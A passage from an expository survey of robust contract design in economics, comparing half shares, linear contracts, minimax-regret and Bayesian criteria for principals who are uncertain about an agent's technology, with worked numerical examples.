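The landlord does as well as with the half share only if this fraction is at least 1/2 at every output. The marginal reward $p'(y)$ times his average share $1 - p(y)/y$ must then be at least 1/4. But a product of the form $r(1-r)$ is at most 1/4, with equality only at $r = 1/2$.

Near zero output, the worker's marginal and average rewards are equal, so both must be 1/2. At higher outputs the marginal reward can't be below the average, or the product would be less than $p'(y)[1-p'(y)]$, which is at most 1/4. The average reward therefore never falls. It can't keep rising, since the worker never gets more than he produces. Where it levels off, the marginal and average rewards become equal again, so both must be 1/2. Since the average reward starts and ends at 1/2 and never falls, it is 1/2 at every output.

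This proof assumes that every output is the best choice for some worker. Most of the paper goes into removing that assumption.

### When half is the wrong share

The even split remains the only reward with the best ratio if the landlord also allows for cost functions that are not quadratic, provided that marginal cost starts at zero and rises with output at a rate that never falls. This is because the even split earns at least half the benchmark for each of these functions.

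The result does not hold when costs are completely arbitrary. Suppose the worker can produce a little at no cost, and each further unit costs him 0.6 up to some very large output. With a half share, he stops when the free output runs out. The surplus he leaves unproduced can be arbitrarily large, so the landlord's fraction of the benchmark can be arbitrarily close to zero. Hurwicz and Shapiro prove that if the half share is still optimal, then so is every other reward they allow. The landlord therefore can't use the ratio to choose among these rewards.

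More knowledge can also make the half share wrong. If the landlord knows that $a$ is greater than 1, paying $y/2 + y^2/2$ earns him more than the half share does with every possible worker. When $a = 2$, he earns 0.069 instead of 0.063. If he knows that cost is proportional to $y^n$ for a particular $n$, the best linear share is $1/n$, so a worker with cubic costs should get a third. And if the worker values a reward $r$ at $r^\gamma$, for some unknown $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the linear contract with the best ratio gives him a quarter.

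The half share is thus a result only about quadratic costs of unknown scale. More generally, a constant share may work well when the landlord knows the shape of the worker's costs but not their scale.

### Constant shares in procurement

Bergemann and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a buyer who doesn't know a supplier's costs. The buyer values a quantity $q$ at $q^\sigma/\sigma$, with $\sigma$ between 0 and 1. A higher $\sigma$ means extra units lose value more slowly. The buyer offers to pay a fixed share $z$ of this value, whatever quantity the supplier delivers. The benchmark is the largest total surplus the two could create.

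If each unit costs the supplier the same unknown amount, the buyer gets a fraction

$$\frac{(1-z)\,z^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}}{1-\sigma}$$

of the benchmark. The unit cost has dropped out, as $a$ did for the landlord. The best share is $z = \sigma$, which secures a fraction $\sigma^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$, and no other payment rule, however complicated, secures more. This fraction falls from 1 to $1/e$, or about 0.37, as $\sigma$ goes from 0 to 1.

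At $\sigma = 1/2$ the buyer pays half and secures half. This is the landlord's problem in different units, because a constant unit cost in $q$ becomes a quadratic cost in $y$ if output $y$ stands for the value of the goods to the buyer. Other values of $\sigma$ correspond to other known exponents, with $\sigma$ equal to the $1/n$ in the landlord's problem. Hurwicz and Shapiro had shown only that $1/n$ was the best share among linear contracts in those cases.

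Bergemann and colleagues then let the supplier's unit costs rise with quantity in any way. A constant share still has the best ratio, but the guarantee is lower. At $\sigma = 1/2$ the buyer's best share is about 0.41, and it secures about 41% of the surplus instead of 50%. The worst case is a supplier who can deliver some units for free and must pay a constant unit cost for any more. The buyer pays for the free units and doesn't get extra units that would have been worth their cost. As $\sigma$ approaches 1 the guarantee now goes to zero, so it is of little use to a buyer with very elastic demand.

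### Regulators who minimize regret

A regulator who writes rules for many firms is even less likely to know each one's technology. Guo and Shmaya (2019), in *Robust Monopoly Regulation*, study a regulator who knows neither the demand for a monopolist's product nor the cost of making it. The regulator's payoff is consumers' surplus plus a fraction $g$ of the firm's profit. With full information, the regulator could order the efficient quantity, pay the firm its cost, and give consumers the whole surplus. Regret is therefore the surplus lost because the firm produces the wrong amount, plus $1-g$ times the firm's profit.

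Suppose the regulator caps the price at $k$, and every consumer values the product at $v$, the highest value possible. If production is free, the firm serves everybody at price $k$, and the regulator's regret is $(1-g)k$. If the firm instead has a fixed cost just above $k$, it shuts down, and society loses a surplus of about $v - k$. The two regrets are equal when

$$k = \frac{v}{2-g}.$$

A regulator who cares only about consumers ($g = 0$) should cap the price at half the highest value, and Guo and Shmaya prove that no policy has a lower maximum regret. A regulator who also cares about profit does better by also subsidizing each unit sold to bring the firm's revenue per unit up to the cap, and limiting the total subsidy so that the firm doesn't produce far too much. The maximum regret under the best policy is half of $v$ when profit doesn't count and about a fifth of $v$ when it counts fully.

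They choose regret over the max-min criterion because max-min would be useless here. Consumers might value the product at less than it costs to make, so every policy has a worst-case payoff of zero or less. Such a market has no surplus to protect, and they argue that the regulator should worry about markets that have one.

Durandard and Ghersengorin (2025), in *Robust Regulation of Labour Contracts*, apply the same idea to a setting closer to the principal's. A firm knows what its worker can do and offers him a contract. The regulator doesn't know, and can only restrict the contracts that the firm may offer. The regulator counts the worker's surplus $h$ times as heavily as the firm's profit, with $h \ge 1$. The optimal rule is a minimum piece rate: the firm must pay the worker at least a share

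$$\ell = \frac{h-1}{2h-1}$$

of whatever he produces, and may pay more in any form it likes. If $h = 1$ the minimum is zero, so the regulator leaves the firm alone. If $h = 2$ it is a third, and for very large $h$ it approaches a half.

If the minimum is too high, some firms will not hire, and the regulator's largest regret is $h\,e^{(2\ell-1)/(1-\ell)}(1-\ell)\bar{y}$, where $\bar{y}$ is the highest possible mean output. If the minimum is too low, firms hire but hold output down to keep more of the surplus, and the largest regret is $h\,e^{-1/h}(1-\ell)\bar{y}$. Setting the two equal gives the formula for $\ell$. Because $\bar{y}$ cancels out, the regulator doesn't need to know it, unlike the principal who had to guess $Y$.

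The worst technologies in this model are those where every action leads to either zero or maximum output. The firm then learns as little as possible from output about what the worker did, so motivating him is expensive. Against such technologies any contract works like a linear one, as in Zuo's argument, but here the linear contract is only a lower bound, and the firm may offer a more complicated contract above it.

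### How quickly regret falls with better information

A principal might be able to learn more about the agent before she commits to a contract, such as by running trials. Bernasconi and colleagues ask how much this would reduce her regret. In their model, she knows every action and the distribution of output it produces, but is unsure of the actions' costs. They put all rewards and costs between 0 and 1 and measure her uncertainty by $d$, the largest amount by which the cost of any single action could vary.

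In simple cases her regret is no larger than $d$. If an action produces 1 for certain and costs between 0.30 and 0.31, she can pay 0.31 for that output and regret at most 0.01. When output is noisy, a small uncertainty can cause much larger regret. Suppose one action produces 1 for certain and costs either nothing or 0.005, and another costs nothing and produces 1 with probability 0.9. To get the agent to choose the first action when it costs 0.005, she must pay him 0.05 for success, because that action raises the probability of success by only 0.1. If it turns out to cost nothing, she has overpaid by 0.05. If she pays less and it does cost 0.005, she earns at most 0.90 when she could have earned 0.95. So with any single contract, her largest regret is at least 0.05, ten times her uncertainty about the cost.

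Bernasconi and colleagues use examples of this type to show that the largest regret can be as high as $\sqrt{2d}/4$, even if the principal can offer menus of random contracts. They also show that she can always keep it below $4\sqrt{2d}$ with one ordinary contract. Quartering her uncertainty therefore roughly halves her regret. The two bounds differ by a factor of 16, and the upper one is of little use unless $d$ is very small. At $d = 0.01$, it allows a regret of 0.57 on a project worth at most 1.

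The upper bound comes from taking a contract that would be optimal for some possible set of costs and giving the agent an additional small share $\alpha$ of whatever the principal would have kept under it. If his true costs differ from the assumed ones by up to $d$, he may switch to another action, but only one that reduces what she would have kept by at most $2d/\alpha$. With any larger drop, he would lose more through his share than he could gain from the difference in costs. The added share itself costs her at most $\alpha$. Choosing $\alpha = \sqrt{2d}$ makes the two losses equal, for a total of $2\sqrt{2d}$. The benchmark can also vary by $2\sqrt{2d}$ between sets of costs, which accounts for the rest of the bound.

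Finding the exact contract with the least regret is computationally hard in this model, and so is getting very close to it in general. Bernasconi and colleagues suggest an approximation. The principal picks a finite set of cost vectors so that every possible cost vector is close to one in the set, finds the best contract for that set, and adds a small share of her profit in the same way. This runs quickly only if a fairly small set is enough. Their bounds may also interest a Bayesian principal, because her expected shortfall can't exceed the largest regret under any prior that puts no weight on costs outside the range considered.

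### Choosing the benchmark

So far the running example has compared each linear contract with the best linear contract for the technology. The landlord's benchmark in Hurwicz and Shapiro's model is higher, at $1/4a$. His half share earns $1/8a$, which is 50% of that benchmark but 100% of what the best linear contract earns.

The principal in the running example could also count nonlinear contracts in her benchmark. In T2 she could pay 16 for an output of exactly 100 and nothing otherwise. The agent would then take the known action and leave her with 84. In T3 she could pay 112 for an output of exactly 500 and keep 388. Her benchmarks would be 84, 84 and 388 instead of 84, 68 and 380.

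| Agent's share | Regret in T1 | Regret in T2 | Regret in T3 | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 8 | 46 | 8 | **46** |
| 0.32 | 16 | 16 | 48 | 48 |

She still chooses 0.24, but its regret is now 46 against 48 for the alternative, instead of 30 against 40. If the shortcut were slightly less productive, she would choose the alternative. With an output of 46 instead of 50, for example, a share of 0.24 would earn her 34.96 in T2, and her regret would be about 49.

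This benchmark is a little odd if she offers only linear contracts. If she can write nonlinear ones, she could pay 16 for exactly 100 and 112 for exactly 500, and she would have no regret under any of the three technologies. She may avoid such a contract because it performs badly against technologies not on her list. But then she is measuring her linear contract's regret against contracts that she has good reason not to offer.

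In *Calibrated Incentive Contracts*, Chassang (2011) compares the principal's performance with that of simple contracts that would serve her well but that limited liability rules out, instead of with what she could achieve if she knew the technology perfectly. The principal deals with the agent over many periods, and Chassang calibrates the payments over time to what those infeasible contracts would have delivered. The resulting performance bounds hold whatever process generates returns, even if past returns are no guide to future ones.

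The benchmark can matter less than these examples suggest. In his lecture slides *Robust Contract Design*, Pavan observes that if Guo and Shmaya's regulator knows demand and is uncertain only about cost, the best policy pays the firm a constant fraction $1/(2-g)$ of the value that consumers get. Bergemann and colleagues also arrive at a constant fraction, although they divide by the surplus instead of subtracting from it. A regulator who cares only about consumers ($g = 0$) always pays half, while their buyer's share depends on how elastic demand is.

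### Options that change the choice without being chosen

Because the benchmark depends on what the principal could have done, her ranking of two contracts can depend on whether a third is available. Suppose there are two states of the world and two options, $x$ and $y$, and then a third option $z$ becomes available.

| Option | Payoff in state 1 | Payoff in state 2 | Largest regret without $z$ | Largest regret with $z$ |
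|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 6 | 2 | **2** | 5 |
| $y$ | 3 | 4 | 3 | **3** |
| $z$ | 0 | 7 | – | 6 |

Without $z$, the best possible payoff is 6 in state 1 and 4 in state 2. The largest regret is 2 for $x$ and 3 for $y$, so she picks $x$. Adding $z$ raises the best possible payoff in state 2 to 7. The largest regret of $x$ then rises to 5 while that of $y$ stays at 3, so she switches to $y$. She doesn't choose $z$ because its largest regret is higher than that of either $x$ or $y$.

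A max-min principal would pick $y$ in both cases. A Bayesian principal would compare the expected payoffs of $x$ and $y$, which $z$ doesn't affect. Under the competitive ratio, as under regret, the ranking of $x$ and $y$ depends on whether $z$ is available, since they tie at one half without $z$ and $y$ ranks higher with it.

This can easily happen with contracts. Suppose the principal in the running example first considers only linear contracts and measures regret against the best of them in each technology, so that she chooses a share of 0.24. Her lawyer then allows a bonus of 16 for an output of exactly 100. The bonus would earn her 84 in every technology, which leaves a regret of 296 in T3, so she rejects it. But it raises the benchmark in T2 from 68 to 84. The largest regret of the 0.24 contract is now 46, against 40 for 0.32, so she switches to 0.32. If the lawyer next allows a bonus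 of 112 for exactly 500, as a separate contract that she can't combine with the first, the benchmark in T3 rises to 388. She rejects this bonus too, but she goes back to 0.24, because its largest regret is still 46 and that of 0.32 is now 48.

Herman Chernoff made this objection to the minimax-regret criterion in 1954, and Hurwicz and Shapiro cite him when they concede that regret has disadvantages. Those who accept the criterion have several replies.

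*Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011) treats such reversals as the behavioural sign of ambiguity. If the principal had a single prior, $z$ could never change how she ranked $x$ and $y$, so an observer can infer from a reversal that she has no single prior. This explains the reversals but doesn't show that they are wise, since a max-min principal also faces ambiguity and never reverses her choice in this way.

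Guo and Shmaya give a more practical defence, which they take from Leonard Savage, the statistician who proposed the criterion. If a committee must choose, and its members have the same goals but disagree about probabilities, the option with the smallest maximum regret is the one that no member can regard as a serious mistake. On this reading, it is reasonable for the availability of $z$ to matter. Before $z$ was available, a member who was sure of state 2 would have given up only 2 by agreeing to $x$. Now she would give up 5, so she has a stronger complaint. The defence is weaker for a principal who decides alone and answers to nobody.

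The principal can also avoid the problem by fixing the benchmark in advance. Total surplus depends on the technology, not on which contracts she may write, so if she measures regret against it, a contract she rejects can't affect how she ranks the others. Hurwicz and Shapiro, Bergemann and colleagues, and Guo and Shmaya all use total surplus. In the running example it happens to equal the nonlinear benchmark of 84, 84 and 388, so she would choose 0.24 over 0.32 whatever her lawyer said about bonuses. When output is noisy, however, even a principal who knew the technology might be unable to capture the whole surplus, because the agent's effort would still be hidden and his pay could not be negative. Part of her measured regret would then be a loss that knowing the technology could not have prevented.

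## Putting probabilities on what the agent can do

A Bayesian principal has a prior over the agent's possible technologies and offers the contract with the highest expected payoff under it. She needs no benchmark, so the contracts she rejects can't change how she ranks the others.

For linear contracts and a short list of technologies, this takes only a few sums, because she has to check only a share of zero and the crossings, which are the shares at which the agent would switch actions in at least one technology. The next table shows her expected payoff in the running example under three priors on T1, T2 and T3.

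| Prior | Share 0 | Share 0.16 | Share 0.24 | Share 0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.85, 0.14, 0.01) | 7.0 | **78.1** | 73.7 | 70.7 |
| (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 10.0 | 75.6 | **129.2** | 122.4 |
| (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | 30.0 | 58.8 | 83.6 | **95.2** |

So any of the three crossings can be the best choice. If the probabilities are $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, the principal prefers 0.24 to 0.16 when

$$296\,p_3 > 8\,p_1 + 4\,p_2,$$

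because the larger share earns her 296 more in T3 and slightly less in the other two technologies. She prefers 0.32 to 0.24 when $30\,p_2 > 8\,p_1 + 40\,p_3$.

The first condition shows how much can depend on an unlikely breakthrough. Under the first prior, T3 has a probability of 1% and she offers 0.16. If she raises that probability to 2.5%, taking the difference from T1, she offers 0.24. It's hard to see how she could justify one probability over the other for an action nobody has seen. A small mistake in the probability costs her little, since the two shares have almost the same expected payoff near the switch (78.1 and 78.3 in this case). But a large mistake, such as acting on the first prior when the second is correct, reduces her expected payoff from 129.2 to 75.6.

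### A continuous prior

The principal may not have a list of technologies. Suppose she knows the usual two actions and believes that the agent has one more, which costs him nothing and has mean output $X$. She thinks $X$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 200.

With a share $\alpha$ of at least 0.16, the agent takes the known action if $X$ is at most $t = 100 - 16/\alpha$, and otherwise takes the unknown one. The principal's expected payoff is

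$$(1-\alpha)\left[100\cdot\frac{t}{200} + \int_t^{200}\frac{x}{200}\,dx\right] = (1-\alpha)\left[100 + \frac{t(200-t)}{400}\right].$$

At the max-min share of 0.40, $t$ is 60 and her expected payoff is 0.6 × 121 = 72.6, about twice her guarantee of 36. Lowering the share to about 0.21 raises her expected payoff to 87.3, the most she can get from any share that covers the cost of the known action.

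A share just above zero does better still. The agent then always takes the unknown action, whose output averages 100, and the principal keeps nearly all of it. But this contract guarantees her nothing, since the unknown action might produce no output.

The prior favors such a low share because it puts a 70% probability on $X$ being above 60, which means the agent can probably do good work for free. If she knew $X$, she would have to pay a share of $16/(100-X)$ to keep the agent on the known action, which is worth doing only if $X$ is no more than 60. Above that, she would rather pay nothing and collect $X$.

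Small changes to the prior raise her best share well above zero. If she gives T1, where there is no unknown action, a probability of more than about 14%, her best share jumps from nearly zero to about 0.2. If she keeps the original prior but lowers the upper limit on $X$ from 200 to 100, her best share is 0.28, with an expected payoff of 60.2. The jump occurs at a limit of about 133. The upper limit of a uniform prior can therefore determine the contract, as the limit $Y$ did for the regret criterion, even though such a prior may seem to express ignorance.

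### The textbook contract

The principal has compared only linear contracts so far, but economists who take the Bayesian approach usually look for the best contract of any shape. In the running example, the best contract pays bonuses for outputs of exactly 100 and exactly 500. It gives the principal the whole surplus in each technology, so it is optimal under every prior on T1, T2 and T3, but it can do very badly if the agent's technology is not one of these three.

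The standard model of moral hazard, which Bengt Holmström published in 1979, leads to contracts of this type because it assumes that the principal knows the agent's options exactly. In Carroll's version, output $y$ has density $f(y \mid H)$ under high effort and $f(y \mid L)$ under low effort. If the principal is risk-neutral and the agent is risk-averse with utility $u$, the best contract that induces high effort satisfies

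$$\frac{1}{u'(w(y))} = \lambda + \mu\left(1 - \frac{f(y \mid L)}{f(y \mid H)}\right),$$

where $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are constants. The left side rises with pay. The agent therefore earns more for outputs that are unlikely under low effort, whether or not they are worth more to the principal.

Carroll regards this as a fundamental insight because it implies that contracts should reward evidence that the agent did the right thing, rather than good results as such. But he points out that real performance contracts do not contain likelihood ratios, and that someone who wanted to write them into a contract would struggle to specify the two densities.

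An error in those densities can be costly. Suppose high effort costs 16 and produces 0, 100 or 200 with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Low effort costs nothing and produces the same outputs with probabilities 0.67, 0.30 and 0.03. If both parties are risk-neutral, the best contract pays only for an output of 200, which has the highest likelihood ratio (0.1/0.03). The bonus must be 16/0.07, or about 229, so the principal pays the agent more than the output is worth. Her expected payoff is 77.1.

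Suppose that low effort actually produces 200 with probability 0.04 and 0 with probability 0.66. High effort then adds only 0.06 × 229 = 13.7 to the agent's expected pay, so he shirks, and the principal's payoff falls to 28.9. If she had known these probabilities, she would have paid a bonus of 32 for an output of exactly 100 and nothing for 200. A change of one percentage point in the probabilities therefore moves the entire reward from an output of 200 to an output of 100. Paying the agent 26% of output would have earned her 74 in both cases.

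When the technology is known, computing the optimal contract is straightforward. Dütting and colleagues describe solving one linear program for each action to find the lowest expected pay that induces it, then choosing the most profitable action. They add that the resulting contracts are often hard to interpret, may pay less for better results, and can change a good deal after small changes in the inputs.

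### Bayesian arguments for linear contracts

In some models, a principal who knows all the relevant probabilities still does best with a linear contract. *Bayesian Analysis of Linear Contracts* (Alon, Dütting and colleagues, 2022) cites one by Peter Diamond from 1998, in which the agent chooses whether to work and can also freely choose how output varies around its mean. Diamond showed that no contract induces effort more cheaply than a linear one.

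T2 shows why. Work has a mean output of 100 and costs the agent 16, while the shortcut has a mean output of 50 and is free. A bonus of 16 for an output of exactly 100 was enough to get him to work when he couldn't reshape his output. If he can, he can turn the shortcut into an even chance of 100 or nothing, which earns him an expected 8, while work earns him 16 − 16 = 0.

More complicated contracts have the same problem. Let $P$ be the most the agent can expect to be paid when he works. With the shortcut he can get at least $P/2$, by copying his working output half the time and producing nothing otherwise. He works only if $P - 16 \ge P/2$, so the principal must pay him at least an expected 32, which is what a share of 0.32 pays.

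Walton and Carroll credit Diamond with the idea that nonlinear pay invites gaming when the agent has many possible actions. In Diamond's model, the principal knows the mean output and cost of each effort level. She chooses a linear contract because the agent has so much freedom in choosing actions, not because of uncertainty. In Carroll's worst-case model, the agent has that freedom because the principal cannot rule it out.

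Holmström and Paul Milgrom had given a different argument for linear contracts in 1987, in which the agent works over a period of time and can see how he is doing. Gottlieb and Moreira (2011) explain in *Simultaneous Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard* that a linear contract keeps such an agent from adjusting his effort along the way. Holmström and Milgrom thought that linear rules were probably popular because they are robust, and suspected that no traditional Bayesian model could make this point well. Alon and colleagues start from that conjecture.

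### When the agent's type comes from a known distribution

Much recent work puts a prior on the agent's whole technology, called his type. *Bayesian Agency* (Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti, 2021) gives each type its own cost and outcome distribution for every action, and assumes the principal knows how likely each type is. The calculation is the same as at the start of the section, except that she may use any contract with nonnegative payments.

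Even with a single known type, a linear contract can earn the principal far less than the best contract. Suppose the agent has three actions, which produce outputs of 1, 10 and 100 with certainty and cost him 0, 8.1 and 97.2. The principal must give him 90% of output to get him to take the second action, and 99% to get him to take the third. Either way she keeps 1, the same as if she pays him nothing. If she instead pays him 97.2 only when output is exactly 100, she keeps 2.8. Adding more actions of this kind widens the gap. Dütting and colleagues prove that with $n$ actions the best contract can earn up to $n$ times as much as the best linear one, but no more. The gap is large only when there are many actions and both outputs and costs vary widely.

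The gap can also grow in proportion to the number of types, even if each type has only two actions. Castiglioni and colleagues find that this happens in extreme cases where the rewards at stake are exponentially small. A linear contract still earns the principal at least a constant fraction of the optimum, minus a tiny fixed loss.

The principal may not be able to find anything better than a linear contract. Castiglioni and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to compute the optimal contract, or any contract whose worst-case shortfall grows more slowly than the number of types. Linear contracts already come about that close, and she can find the best one by checking the crossings. The optimum is easy to compute only if the number of types or the number of outcomes is small. A principal who follows the Bayesian criterion exactly may therefore be unable to compute the optimal contract, even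 if she has a good prior.

Alon and colleagues reach a more favorable result for agents who differ only in skill. Action $i$ requires $\gamma_i$ units of effort and has a mean output $R_i$. An agent of type $c$ bears a cost of $c$ per unit, so the action costs him $\gamma_i c$. The principal knows the distribution $G$ of $c$ and its density $g$. If the least skilled agent earns nothing, her expected payoff from a contract that leads type $c$ to take action $i(c)$ is

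$$\mathbb{E}\left[R_{i(c)} - \gamma_{i(c)}\,\varphi(c)\right], \qquad \varphi(c) = c + \frac{G(c)}{g(c)}.$$

The second term of $\varphi(c)$ reflects the extra pay the principal must give more skilled agents because they could pretend to be less skilled.

If $c$ is uniform between zero and some upper limit, $G(c)/g(c)$ equals $c$, so $\varphi(c) = 2c$. The principal would like each agent to maximize $R_i - 2\gamma_i c$. An agent with a half share maximizes $R_i/2 - \gamma_i c$, which is half of that, so he makes the choice she wants. A half share is therefore the best contract of any shape, provided the least skilled agent is not worth employing. Hurwicz and Shapiro's landlord chose the same share without any prior, although he compared ratios, while the principal here compares expected payoffs.

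For other distributions a linear contract is only approximately optimal. The argument rests on the observation that an agent with cost $\alpha c$ and a share of $\alpha$ makes the same choice as an agent with cost $c$ who keeps everything, since

$$\alpha R_i - \gamma_i\,\alpha c = \alpha\,(R_i - \gamma_i c).$$

Suppose a fraction $q$ of agents have costs below $c_q$. With a share of $\alpha$, each of them produces at least as much as any agent with a cost above $c_q/\alpha$ would produce if he kept all his output. The principal keeps $1-\alpha$ of what they produce. So if agents with costs above $c_q/\alpha$ account for a fraction $\eta$ of the total surplus, she earns at least $(1-\alpha)\,q\,\eta$ of that total. For example, if she offers a half share and agents with more than twice the median cost account for half the total surplus, she earns at least an eighth of the total.

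An eighth is a small share, but it is a share of the entire surplus, which even the best contract cannot capture. The bound improves with better-behaved distributions, and a linear contract earns at least a quarter of the surplus if the density of $c$ starts at zero cost and never rises. Alon and colleagues advise against taking such constants literally and stress that the bound does not get worse as the number of actions grows, whereas it does when the principal knows the agent's type. In the example with outputs of 1, 10 and 100, the special contract gained its advantage from a surplus of 2.8 on an output of 100, and that surplus would disappear if the agent's costs were 3% higher.

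A wide prior is not enough for this result. The agent's cost might range from 1 to 100, with the work worth doing only when the cost is very close to 1. The principal's problem is then much the same as if she knew the cost, and linear contracts can again do badly.

In these models the principal may also gain by letting the agent choose from a menu of contracts, whereas a menu could not raise her guarantee under the max-min criterion. Alon and colleagues show that the best menu may need about as many contracts as there are agent types. They also find that the principal's optimal payoff can fall when the distribution shifts toward lower costs.

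Gottlieb and Moreira obtain much smaller menus in a model with two effort levels and two outcomes, where the principal has a continuous prior over the agent's chances of success with and without effort. If effort raises expected output by no more than twice its cost, and the prior meets a further condition, the best menu has at most three contracts. A longer menu would give the agent too many ways to cheat, because a talented agent who shirks can look exactly like a less talented one who works.

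### Where a prior could come from

All of these results take the prior as given. The obvious source of a prior is experience with earlier contracts. Suppose the principal starts with the prior (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and can run one trial at a share of 0.24. The agent will produce 100 in T1, 50 in T2 and 500 in T3, so one observation reveals his technology. She can then offer the best share for that technology, and her expected payoff per period rises from 129.2 to 140.

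A trial at 0.16 would be less informative, because the agent produces 100 in both T1 and T3. An agent who has a breakthrough but no reason to use it looks the same as one who has none. Past data can show what the agent does under contracts already tried, but may reveal little about what he would do for a larger share.

Antic and Georgiadis (2022), in *Robust Contracts*, ask what a principal can conclude from such data alone. They give the example of a car dealer who wants a new pay plan for the sales staff. The usual method is to assume a particular form for the employees' options and preferences, and then estimate the unknown parameters from how output changed when pay changed. Antic and Georgiadis cite work that applied this method to the sales force of a contact lens manufacturer, and a result that, in Holmström's model, testing two contracts can provide enough information to find the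 best one.

They drop these assumptions. Their principal has seen the distribution of output under some past contracts, but she knows neither the costs of the agent's actions nor what else he could do. She has no prior and chooses the contract that does best in the worst case. If she has data on only one contract, she should keep it. Suppose she has always paid the agent 30% of output and he has always produced 100. If she keeps paying 30%, she can count on earning 70, because he already had his whole technology when he chose the action that produces 100. If she cuts his share, he might stop working, because his cost could be 30. If she raises it, he might do the same work for more money.

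This guarantee is much better than the 36 she could secure in Carroll's model, where she knew the agent's cost but had never seen how he responds to a contract. A new linear contract could guarantee her more than 70 only if she knew that the cost was below about 2.7.

With data on two contracts, the principal can sometimes improve on both by mixing one of them with a contract that gives the agent all the output. If both past contracts were linear, she can't, and should keep the more profitable one. Antic and Georgiadis applied their method to data from a large experiment in which different groups did the same task for different pay. They treated each of the 127 possible subsets of the seven purely financial schemes as the set of known contracts. In every case, the most profitable known contract had the best guarantee. They suggest this may be why firms experiment so little with pay. The result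 assumes all participants are identical and ignores estimation error, but allowing for differences between people would only strengthen the case for keeping the old contract.

A principal who experiments can learn much more, and how fast she learns depends on which contracts she considers. In their survey, Dütting and colleagues report bounds by Zhu and colleagues (2023) for a principal who meets a new agent in each of $S$ rounds and sees only the outcome. For linear contracts, her average loss per round relative to the best share can fall roughly as $S^{-1/3}$. For general contracts with $m$ outcomes, in the worst case her average loss relative to the best contract can't fall faster than $S^{-1/(m+2)}$. Ignoring constants, reducing the average loss to 0.1 with ten outcomes would take about a thousand rounds for linear contracts and a trillion for general ones.

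Linear contracts are easier to learn because the principal loses little by offering slightly too large a share. In T3 the best share is 0.24, which gives her a payoff of 380. Offering 0.25 loses her only 5, but if she offers 0.23, the agent doesn't use the breakthrough and her payoff drops to 77. With a general contract, she has no simple way to tell which payments to raise.

*New Perspectives in Online Contract Design* (Zuo, 2024) shows that the number of trials the principal needs to learn the best contract can grow polynomially instead of exponentially if every agent has the same type and effort has diminishing returns. The principal tries only linear contracts, uses the responses to work out the agents' costs and output distributions, and then computes the best general contract.

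A single agent who thinks ahead is harder to learn from. In T1, an agent with a share of 0.16 gains nothing by working, so he can stay idle until the principal offers more. For such agents, Zuo designs a mechanism whose total loss, relative to the best fixed share, grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. Still, the principal can't treat a strategic agent's output as a measure of what the agent can do.

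### Small errors in the model

Even good data leave some error, and the best contract for a slightly wrong model can perform very badly. Carroll gives the example of a seller who thinks a buyer's value for an item is 1, 2 or 3, with equal probability. She charges 2 and expects to earn 4/3. If the middle value is really 1.99, a buyer with that value won't buy, and her expected profit halves to 2/3. The principal in the running example faces the same risk if she is sure of T1 and offers 0.16. She expects 84, but she earns nothing if the known action costs 16.1 instead of 16.

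In *Sellers with misspecified models*, Madarász and Prat (2017) propose a repair in which the seller finds the best menu for her model, then lowers each price by a fixed fraction of the profit the item would have brought her. The discount works like the small added share that Bernasconi and colleagues use against errors about the agent's costs. Buyers may still choose something other than what she predicted, but nothing much less profitable.

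An earlier draft, *Screening with an Approximate Type Space* (Madarász and Prat, 2010), gives explicit figures. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest distance between a true type and the type that represents it in the model, and let $K$ measure how quickly preferences change with type. If the largest possible profit is 1, the discount should be $\sqrt{2K\varepsilon}$, and the seller loses at most $4\sqrt{2K\varepsilon}$ compared with the most she could have earned had she known the truth. When $K\varepsilon$ is 0.005, she gives up 10% of her profit on each item and loses at most 0.4. To reduce these figures to 1% and 0.04, she needs a model a hundred times as accurate.

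Madarász and Prat also prove that if the seller starts from the best menu for her model and doesn't use some form of profit sharing, her worst-case loss doesn't vanish even as the model approaches the truth. Improving the model is therefore not enough if she then acts as if it were exactly right.

Carroll and Meng (2016), in *Locally robust contracts for moral hazard*, apply the idea to a principal who is slightly unsure how the agent's actions affect output. She takes the contract $w$ that is best for her model and refunds a small fraction $\tau$ of her profit to the agent, so that he gets

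$$w(y) + \tau\,[\,y - w(y)\,] = (1-\tau)\,w(y) + \tau y.$$

This is a mixture of the original contract and one that gives the agent all the output, the same form that Antic and Georgiadis found for a principal with data on two contracts. Carroll and Meng show that, for small errors, it is essentially the best adjustment that doesn't depend on the details of the problem. According to Carroll's survey, its loss is at most of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, and no other such adjustment can guarantee a loss of smaller order.

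In the running example, refunding 5% of the principal's profit raises the agent's share from 0.16 to 0.202. If her model is right, she earns 79.8 instead of 84, and she still earns 79.8 if the known action costs anything up to 20.2. But the refund protects her only against errors about actions already in her model. If the agent also has the shortcut from T2, he takes it and her payoff falls to 39.9. Over all technologies that contain the known action, a share of 0.202 guarantees her only about 16.6.

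## What decision theory says for and against each criterion

Even with a payoff table, the principal still has to choose a criterion. Decision theorists compare criteria by proving which axioms, or general conditions on how a person chooses, each one satisfies. The Bayesian criterion has the best-known axioms. *On rereading Savage* (2021) repeats the statistician Dennis Lindley's demand that people who reject the Bayesian approach say which of its axioms they don't accept. Supporters of max-min and of minimax regret can both do this, but they reject different axioms.

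### Wald's game against Nature

The max-min criterion entered decision theory through statistics. Abraham Wald considered a statistician who must choose a procedure without knowing which distribution produced the data. Each procedure has an expected loss, or risk, under each possible distribution. A statistician with a prior could average these risks, but Wald thought a prior often does not exist or is unknown. In *Statistical decision functions which minimize the maximum risk*, Wald (1945) instead chose the procedure whose largest risk is smallest. If a loss is a negative payoff, this is the max-min criterion.

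Wald's minimax criterion uses the same mathematics as John von Neumann's theory of two-person zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Wald cast the statistician as one player and Nature as the other, but he conceded that "we can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" the risk (quoted in Giocoli 2011, *From Wald to Savage*). He argued only that it was "perhaps not unreasonable" to act as if Nature did, since the statistician doesn't know what Nature has chosen.

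The running example is a simple game of this kind. With three technologies, the payoff of 68 is the lowest in the row for a share of 0.32 and the highest in the column for T2, so neither the principal, who chooses the share, nor Nature, which chooses the technology, would gain from knowing the other's choice in advance.

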